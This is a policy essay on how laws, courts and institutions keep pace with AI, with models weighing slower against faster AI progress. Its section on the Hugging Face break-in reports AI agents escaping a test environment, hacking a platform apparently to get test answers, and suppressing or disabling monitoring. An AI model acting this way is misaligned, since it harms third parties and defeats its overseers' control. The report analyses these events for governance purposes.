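Some institutions have responded to AI within days, while others are still finishing rules they proposed in 2021. As with earlier technologies, the lag depends on what counts as a response. A *formal response* is an official act, such as passing a law, filing a lawsuit or signing a declaration. An *effective response* changes what people do and reduces harm. The two can come years apart, and a formal response may have no effect.

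| Event | Response | Time elapsed | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app DeepNude makes fake nude pictures, June 2019 | EU ban on such apps applies, 2 December 2026 | 7 years 5 months | Too recent to judge |
| Thomson Reuters sues ROSS Intelligence, May 2020 | Appeal court rules, 29 September 2026 | 6 years 4 months | ROSS had closed its service in 2021 |
| European Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | First bans apply, 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | Eight uses of AI became illegal |
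| The same proposal | Main high-risk rules due to apply, 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | Britain sets up an AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | 11 months | Government staff began testing leading models |
| California's governor vetoes an AI safety bill, September 2024 | A narrower law takes effect, 1 January 2026 | 15 months | Large developers must publish safety plans |
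| Hugging Face discloses a break-in, 16 July 2026 | OpenAI says its agents did it, 21 July | 5 days | The public learned the cause |
| The same break-in | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53, by 24 August | Within 39 days | Nothing by itself, since legislators must amend the law |
| The same break-in | METR publishes an outside investigation, 26 August | 41 days | Outsiders could read how the agents behaved |
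| The same break-in | California sues OpenAI, 16 November | 123 days | Too recent to judge |

### Europe passes a law and postpones part of it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal set stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. According to the European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act*, legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They adopted the law in June 2024. If legislators had finished in early 2022, the law would have lacked that chapter, and they would soon have had to amend it.

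| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
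| Ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent | None | December 2026 |

The high-risk rules are late partly because the technical standards are late. These standards turn a general duty, such as managing quality, into steps a company can follow, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring the same presumption of compliance.

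Legislators took more than three years to pass the AI Act but less than eight months to postpone part of it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. Until the amendment took effect, companies had to prepare for the old deadline.

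The 16-month postponement is long by the standards of AI progress. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models would gain about 19 points in that time, almost the full difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That comparison probably overstates how far the rules will fall behind, because many high-risk uses rely on older kinds of AI. For example, a program that ranks job applicants by a simple statistical formula can be unfair regardless of how quickly the best models improve.

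Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, a problem that a later deadline does not fix. Supporters of the delay can reply that companies should not have to comply before they know what compliance involves. The extra time will be useful if the standards bodies finish their work, but their record so far is poor.

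### Fake images and real enforcement

The same amendment added the ban on "nudification" apps. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists it as a ninth prohibited practice. The ban took effect less than five months after the amendment's official date. Such apps had existed since 2019, so most of the delay came before the amendment.

*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that American social media platforms removed fake images reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. Specific laws covered only the copyright complaints. A victim could therefore get an image removed by claiming to own the original photograph, even though the main harm was the violation of privacy.

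The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. China passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, but Nagar and Eaves report that officials often applied them poorly. Going by the dates of the laws, China adapted about three years before the United States, but this doesn't show whether Chinese victims got images removed any sooner.

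### A break-in that new laws missed

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so several states have written their own rules for the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress had told him that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower and weaker law. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they see an imminent threat of death or injury. They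 face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own plans, according to CalMatters (2025).

The law had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in what it thought was an isolated environment. They escaped onto the internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets.

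At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. All of these conditions must be met at once, and each is open to dispute.

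Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone until they see the kind of information a report should contain. A law that requires a report only after deception is proven therefore puts these steps in the wrong order. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary.

California had its law in time, so speed alone does not explain this failure. The problem was what the law covered. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that the vetoed one, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Nobody can test that, but its audits might at least have given outsiders an earlier look at OpenAI's safeguards. The emergency agency replies that the state never meant SB 53 to make every security incident at an AI company reportable. The governor's office adds that legislators designed the law to be updated.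 In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's implementation of SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when the danger was still largely a forecast. Less than two years later an actual case occurred, but the narrower law did not require anyone to report it.

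### Investigators and prosecutors

Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. In August OpenAI let in outside investigators. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published it 41 days after Hugging Face's announcement, whereas investigations of air crashes often take a year or more.

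The investigators could move fast partly because they agreed to leave out difficult subjects. Mission Local reports that they looked only at events between 26 June and 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. As a result, they could explain how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

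METR has since called for investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes, for example training runs that rewarded it. A full investigation might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Doing both would provide early answers without giving up thoroughness. However, outsiders would need much deeper access than any American law now gives them.

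Government pressure built more slowly. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes how a group of state attorneys general demanded answers from the company. Members of Congress asked for records and got little. California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

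California sued under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. SB 53, the statute written for advanced AI, did not cover the incident, but this much older law gave the state at least a case to argue. This is an example of institutional plasticity, and it supports Dickinson's argument that general law can apply to many new harms.

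It is uncertain whether that case will change anything. The state wants each of the two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. But a court might count far more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

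OpenAI had changed some of its practices before anyone sued. It said it was isolating its tests more strictly, limiting internet access and adding monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also paused some internal work on a new model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

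These responses were fast, and a company can make them without asking a legislature, but they are hard for outsiders to check. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Finding and disclosing this weakness was useful, but monitoring is one of the company's main safeguards.

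### A six-year copyright case

Courts can apply old law to new technology, but this may take years. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. In May 2020, Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a small rival that had used thousands of headnotes to train an AI search tool. ROSS said this was *fair use*, a rule that allows some copying without permission.

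| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Thomson Reuters sues |
| 2021 | ROSS closes its service, citing the cost of the lawsuit |
| September 2023 | The judge leaves the main questions to a jury |
| February 2025 | The judge reverses himself and rejects the fair use defence |
| September 2026 | The appeal court upholds his decision |

Two days before the trial was due to start, the court postponed it and invited new arguments. The judge then changed his mind on nearly every issue, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*. Some of the delay therefore came from the judge reconsidering a hard question, and allowing time for that is one benefit of slow courts.

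The cost of defending against Thomson Reuters' lawsuit forced ROSS to close before any judge had decided whether its product was legal. The appeal ruling came about five years later, too late for ROSS to reopen in any meaningful sense even if it had won. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the decision as the first by an American appeal court on fair use in AI training.

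The ruling also leaves open how copyright law applies to generative AI, the subject of most of the pending lawsuits, because ROSS's tool found existing court opinions and did not write new text. The judges treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises them for holding that the headnotes were protected by copyright. Thomson Reuters sued two and a half years before ChatGPT was released, and companies have since trained several generations of generative models without a final answer on whether they may use copyrighted work.

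### Acting without waiting for a law

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, within a year of ChatGPT's release. It moved quickly because ministers needed money and staff but not a new law. Nagar and Eaves describe it as the world's leading institution for AI testing. However, the institute can't block a company from releasing a model, so its tests reduce harm only if someone acts on the results. Nagar and Eaves also warn that many other governments get technical information that is months or even years out of date, which delays the start of any response.

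AI companies have also moved faster than legislators. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Most of these measures are voluntary, so a company can weaken them as quickly as it adopted them.

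The AI Act fits the description of slow legislation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the institute and the companies' safeguards do not. The report's warning about outdated thresholds applies to laws already in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither threshold counts the computing power a model uses to answer users. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new law, while California's legislature would have to amend SB 53.

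### Sharing information across borders

Governments can share what they learn without first agreeing on a common law. Nagar and Eaves note that Britain's institute already has information-sharing agreements with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. American officials might therefore learn from European authorities about an incident at an American company. Some American state laws, by contrast, restrict what states may share from assessments of how companies use their own models.

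International promises are looser. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which organisations signed at India's AI Impact Summit in 2026, encourage them to disclose data on how people use AI. Nagar and Eaves argue that governments need such data to write better policies. But because disclosure is voluntary, companies can withhold data that reflects badly on them.

### Careers and courses

Professions that require long training may struggle to adapt quickly. A doctorate often takes about five years, so a student who began in the autumn of 2022 chose the subject before ChatGPT was released and may finish in 2027. If many students reconsider their careers within a few months, a department that plans its hiring and admissions a year ahead will learn of it too late to adjust the next intake.

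Teaching has a similar cycle. Nagar and Eaves write that many people in higher education fear AI will make existing assessments unreliable and so reduce the value of universities. A university can prevent one kind of cheating within a term by moving an exam into a supervised hall, but deciding what students should still learn to do without AI takes longer. If teachers revise a course once a year and time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, the best models will handle software tasks about seven times as long by the next revision, and a programming assignment that was too long for AI may have become easy for it.

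### Cyberattacks and known defences

Institutions have to adapt especially quickly in cybersecurity, because attackers can use a new tool as soon as they get it. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. According to AI companies' own security analyses, the users include groups associated with states. This evidence does not show how many more attacks succeed because of AI.

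Organisations already know they should install security updates, require more than a password to log in and keep backups to protect against ordinary cyberattacks, but many have not done so. The problem may therefore not be a missing invention or law. Similarly, manufacturers kept using white phosphorus in matches long after safer matches were on sale.

Speed still matters, because faster attacks do more harm where companies have long neglected basic protection. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10,000 companies lack this protection, and that attackers choose their targets at random. If they can try 500 companies a month, they will break into about 50. If AI lets them try 4,000 a month, they will break into about 400, even though neither their skill nor the companies' defences have changed. Protecting half of the vulnerable companies would cut that number to about 200 a month, and protecting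 all of them would stop these attacks at either speed.

Faster attacks can also make a sound security practice too slow. A company that installs every security update within 30 days is safe from attackers who need 60 days to exploit a newly announced flaw. If AI lets them do it in 10 days, the same company is exposed for up to 20 days each time.

Known remedies do not prevent every intrusion. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's servers, and good security practice can make that harder. But the agents also used a previously undiscovered flaw, so no update existed to fix it.

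Comparing breaches across organisations would help show whether the problem is neglect or a lack of speed. If breaches rise mainly among organisations without basic protection, the priority is to get them to adopt it. If breaches also rise among those that install updates promptly and protect their accounts, attackers are outpacing even good practice, and defenders will need faster ways to find and fix flaws.

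## Would slower AI progress reduce the risk or postpone it?

If AI took ten years instead of five to reach a given capability level, institutions would have five more years to prepare for it. The case for slowing down rests on four premises:

1. The harm from AI depends on the gap between the demands it makes and the safeguards in place.
2. Faster progress widens that gap.
3. Safeguards do not speed up as much as AI does.
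4. People would use the extra time to improve safeguards.

Even if all four are true, slowing AI could still increase the total risk, because other dangers continue in the meantime.

### Does harm depend on the gap?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model from Joe Carlsmith that supports this premise. A developer has a *safety range*, which extends up to the most capable AI it can run safely, and a *capability frontier*, the most capable AI it has built. Safety research extends the range, while other AI research pushes the frontier forward. If the frontier is about to pass the end of the range, the developer has to hold back, and tests that reveal the danger are of little use if it can't.

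The obvious objection to the claim that slower progress reduces risk is that some capabilities may be dangerous however slowly they arrive. If no safeguard against a capability is possible, slower progress would only postpone the harm, unless people used the time to stop anyone from building a system with that capability.

A second problem is that safeguards may be too weak at the start. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the "capability–control gap" as the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. They point out that inadequate safeguards may remain inadequate while the gap narrows. Suppose the required level of safeguards is 50 and the actual level is 20. If the required level rises by one point a year and the actual level by two, safeguards will take 30 years to catch up. Conversely,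 safeguards that start with a large safety margin may remain adequate for years while the gap widens.

Both cases are consistent with the premise, because the danger in each depends on the size of the gap. But they show that slowing AI until safeguards keep pace may not be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a single score can hide a weakness. For example, better monitoring of chatbots does not stop a laboratory from selling dangerous DNA to a customer it has not checked.

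### Does faster progress widen the gap?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to work with the systems at each capability level before better ones replace them. Researchers will then have done less safety research by the time each new level arrives.

Supporters of fast development reply that safety research depends on advanced AI. Results from weak systems may not apply to powerful ones, and powerful systems can do some of the research. Slowing AI would therefore slow safety research too.

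Both sides can be right. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at level 5, and researchers produce one unit of safety work a year with AI at level 1, two at level 2, three at level 3 and four at level 4.

| | One year at each level | Six months at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work after two years | 3 | 5 |
| Years until level 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Safety work when level 5 arrives | 10 | 5 |

Slow development produces less safety work per year than fast development, but twice as much in total before the danger arrives. The total matters more for safety than the yearly rate.

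The example assumes the same number of researchers on both paths. A company that doubled its safety staff whenever it doubled its speed might get just as much safety work done, if twice as many people could do the work in half the time. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that they could not. He thinks work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, so extra staff and money speed up the unsafe work more.

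In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that transition costs rise with the speed of technological change. They mention the effect of Chinese imports on American workers as a possible example, though the studies of those workers did not isolate the effect of speed. They also warn that sudden increases in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

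However, a slow response does not always widen the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki note that existing restrictions may already cover a new system, and that developers can hold a system back until safeguards are ready. If a bank requires a person to approve any transfer over $1,000 made by software, the rule applies to next month's model as well as today's. Rules that limit what any system may do are therefore less affected by the speed of AI progress than rules written for particular systems.

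### Can safeguards speed up too?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and political upheavals of the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In their scenario, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

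If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But people would not think or learn ten times as fast, and many political institutions would keep their fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They expect AI to cause such an acceleration because its total research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. They argue that people would struggle to make decisions fast enough to keep up, but not that faster progress would be worse overall. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions will have more time than the thought experiment implies.

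AI progress may not yet be able to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it could accelerate without more researchers or computing power if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude models gained 16 points after early 2025, so the reported increase works out to about 9 percent per point, which is probably an overestimate. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

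Some safeguards could speed up along with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI advisers might help people make decisions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that language models can improve political discussion. An AI system could summarise thousands of public comments on a bill in minutes, but legislators would still have to agree with one another. Better machine learning can't by itself produce an agreement between China and the United States that removes the incentive for the loser of an AI race to start a war. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

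Fast change may also prompt institutions to act when slow change would not. KIT's *Superintelligence as existential risk*, an argument map of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), includes the claim that society will start to prepare seriously only once development is under way. Recent American politics offers some support. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI but responded to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model with policy measures. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

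Suppose a legislature ignores any technology that kills fewer than 100 people a year but regulates a deadlier one within a year. A technology that kills 90 people a year would kill 2,700 over 30 years without prompting a law. One that spreads quickly and kills 300 people in its first year would prompt a law that prevents most later deaths. White phosphorus roughly followed the first pattern, and the poisonous sulfanilamide medicine roughly followed the second.

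This is a good reason to doubt that slower progress is always safer, and so is the salt experiment, in which worms lost their best genotype under slow change. But relying on disasters to prompt action works only if people can recover from the first one. Near misses or public tests of dangerous capabilities could alert legislators without the deaths.

### Would anyone use the extra time?

MacAskill and Moorhouse list useful work to do in advance, such as developing AI tools for collective decisions and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI. They argue that some of this work must be done early, because a country that would agree to share power before it has a decisive advantage may refuse afterwards. Slower progress would give people more time for such work, but they may not do it, as Europe's overdue AI standards suggest.

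A badly designed pause could also store up progress and release it all at once. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when developers have enough computing power to exploit them. Capability is then

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Now suppose that a government freezes computing power for training while researchers triple the efficiency of their algorithms. Capability stays at 100 throughout the freeze. If developers can then triple their computing power immediately, it jumps to 900.

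The toy calculation in the opening section shows what such a jump could do. In it, demands rise from 10 to 30 at five points a year, while safeguards start at 10 and improve by three points a year.

| Case | Years until demands reach 30 | Safeguards by then | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 | 22 | 8 |
| Four-year pause, no stored progress | 8 | 34 | none |
| Four-year pause, all progress stored | 4 | 22 | 8 |
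| The same, but safeguards improve by only one point a year | 4 | 14 | 16 |

If AI capabilities jump after a pause to where they would have been without it, the gap between capabilities and safeguards is the same as it would have been with no pause. The gap is larger if people improve safeguards more slowly when they have no new systems to learn from.

The worst case is unlikely, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms, so limiting it would slow their work too. A government could also lift the limit gradually. How much progress builds up during a pause depends on what the pause stops. A ban on releasing models, for instance, would let companies keep training better ones in private.

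Rivals may also refuse to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They represent the choice with invented scores, in which a higher number is better for that country:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
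| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Supporters of racing would give each country a score of 2 if both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, for example by making nuclear war more likely. Even so, each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. The lower score makes an agreement more valuable but does not make it safe for a country to hold back alone.

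That would change if racing each other were bad enough for both countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction may be much worse than letting a rival dominate. If both countries scored −1 when both raced, the best response to a racing rival would be to hold back and score 0. They also argue that no country can be sure its rival will race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. The winner may also gain less than it hopes, because the loser could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

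If one of two equally advanced developers stops, the other can keep advancing at the same speed, and the more cautious one loses influence over what happens next. Competition is therefore a strong objection to one developer slowing down alone, though it is a weaker objection if both slow down together.

### Dangers that continue during a delay

The case for slowing AI must also account for dangers that AI might help to end. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that Bostrom appears to have introduced. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next 20 years than in the next ten. A *step risk*, also called a transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, as when a soldier crosses a minefield, and the total generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

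Waiting does not automatically reduce a step risk, which comes from making a transition. It helps if people use the time to make the transition safer, but meanwhile they remain exposed to state risks, which persist for as long as a situation lasts. People who see AI mainly as a step risk therefore have to show that delay would make the transition safer, and to consider state risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that advanced AI might reduce.

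Suppose that a transition to very advanced AI takes five years and has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that stretching it to ten years would give people time to cut that chance to 6 percent. Suppose also that advanced AI would prevent other catastrophes, but only once the transition is complete. The slower transition would then lower the risk from AI but leave people exposed to the other risks for five more years.

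| Background risk per year | Total risk, five-year transition | Total risk, ten-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 percent | 6.0 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 10.9 percent | 7.9 percent |
| 1 percent | 14.4 percent | 15.0 percent |

Five more years of background risk add about one percentage point to the total risk at 0.2 percent a year and nearly five at 1 percent a year. The slower transition is safer if the background risk is below about 0.87 percent a year. At 1 percent, the faster one is slightly safer.

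That break-even point depends on how well people use the time. If five extra years cut the risk of the transition only from 10 to 9 percent, delay is worthwhile only when the background risk is below about 0.2 percent a year. The break-even point also depends on how much of the background risk advanced AI would remove. If it removed only half, the original break-even point would double to about 1.7 percent. If it removed none, delay would add no background risk, because people would face the same dangers in those years with or without advanced AI.

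*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a general rule: keep waiting as long as the chance of a successful transition grows by a larger percentage each year than the background risk. Let the risk of the transition shrink by a fraction λ of itself each year, and let the background risk be b per year. The rule is then to go ahead once the risk of the transition has fallen to

b / (λ + b).

If safety work cuts the risk of the transition by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, people should wait until the transition risk falls to about 1 percent. If the background risk is 1 percent a year, they should go ahead once the transition risk falls to about 9 percent. A government that fears for its own survival faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole, so it may rationally go ahead sooner than is best for everyone else.

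### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extend this reasoning to technology as a whole. They assume that the yearly risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster depends on the level of technology. Some technologies raise this risk and others, such as vaccines, lower it. If civilisation has to pass through every level, the total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

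X = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA.

Let δ(A) be the yearly risk at technology level A, and v(A) the speed at which technology advances through that level. The chance of surviving forever is exp(−X), where X is the integral of δ(A)/v(A) over all the levels a civilisation passes through. If a dangerous stretch carries a risk of 0.5 percent a year, a civilisation has about a 90 percent chance of surviving it if the crossing takes 20 years, and about a 95 percent chance if it takes ten.

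In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stopping progress leads to catastrophe because any constant yearly risk eventually causes one. They compare stopping to sending the world back to 1924 again and again. Each replay might start with less risk than there is today, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century every time.

Growth helps in a second way if governments respond sensibly to danger. As people become richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and staying alive more, so they are willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

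In their worked example, yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent, technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the long-run chance of survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, so the jump would do more harm than good if it carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1 percent. Many people who want to slow AI think the one-off risk is far higher than that.

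The result also assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which policies and tools for safety improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. The yearly risk is

δ = (1 + t)ᵏ × (1 + t)⁻²,

where the first term is dangerous technology, the second is the effect of safety measures, and a larger k means faster technological growth. At k = 0.5 the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. Slowing growth to k = 0.25 raises it to about 26 percent, while speeding growth up to k = 1.5 reduces it to zero. Whether faster growth is safer therefore depends on whether safeguards can speed up too, the same premise on which the case for slowing AI rests.

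Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of spending on safety assumes that governments make the best possible trade-off between safety and consumption. According to a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that an earlier version treats policy as a single decision by a world that maximises its collective welfare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures can weaken or reverse the result, but think the failures would have to be severe and lasting. The long delay in banning white phosphorus matches suggests that such failures do happen, although the danger was much smaller.

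For step risks, the effect of speed depends on how dangerous it is to do many new things at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk from a given amount of progress by 2^(ζ−1), if policy doesn't respond.

| ζ | Risk per year at double speed | Years needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
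| 0.5 | 1.4 times | Half | 0.7 times |
| 1 | Twice | Half | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times | Half | Twice |

At ζ = 1, progress resembles a series of experiments, each with a chance of disaster that doesn't depend on how many run at the same time. Running them faster could bring a disaster sooner but doesn't change the total risk. If experiments interact, or if regulators can check only a few at once, ζ is probably above 1 and slower progress is safer.

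A sensible safety policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, if one measure protects against many experiments at once. For example, a system that monitors wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether laboratories run one dangerous experiment or ten. Protective equipment lacks this advantage because every laboratory needs its own.

In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that growth can be too fast as well as too slow if the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. 2PM still concludes that people can only outrun risk, which goes further than the passage does.

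These models concern technology in general, and slowing AI would not stop all growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. They accept that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. Delaying AI could fit their argument if other research continued, though it would also delay any safety tools that depend on AI.

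### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today would lose a great deal from a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but the risk of dying from the disease grows the longer the patient waits.

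His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, they might live another 1,400, if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. The launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97 percent. If successful AI would extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit falls to about 33 percent.

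Bostrom also calculates the best waiting time, because comparing "now" with "never" doesn't show whether a delay of five years would be worthwhile. In most of his cases, the best wait is less than ten years. The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety improves steadily but fairly slowly. Long delays are less useful if safety improves very quickly, because most of the gain comes early, or very slowly, because waiting gains little.

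These waiting times are probably too short, because Bostrom's main model uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At the lower rate, about 4 percent of people alive today would die during a five-year delay, which almost cancels the gain from the slower transition in the invented case. At 2.5 percent, about 12 percent would die, three times the gain. Both estimates depend on superintelligence preventing those deaths as soon as it arrived, although new treatments take time to test and distribute.

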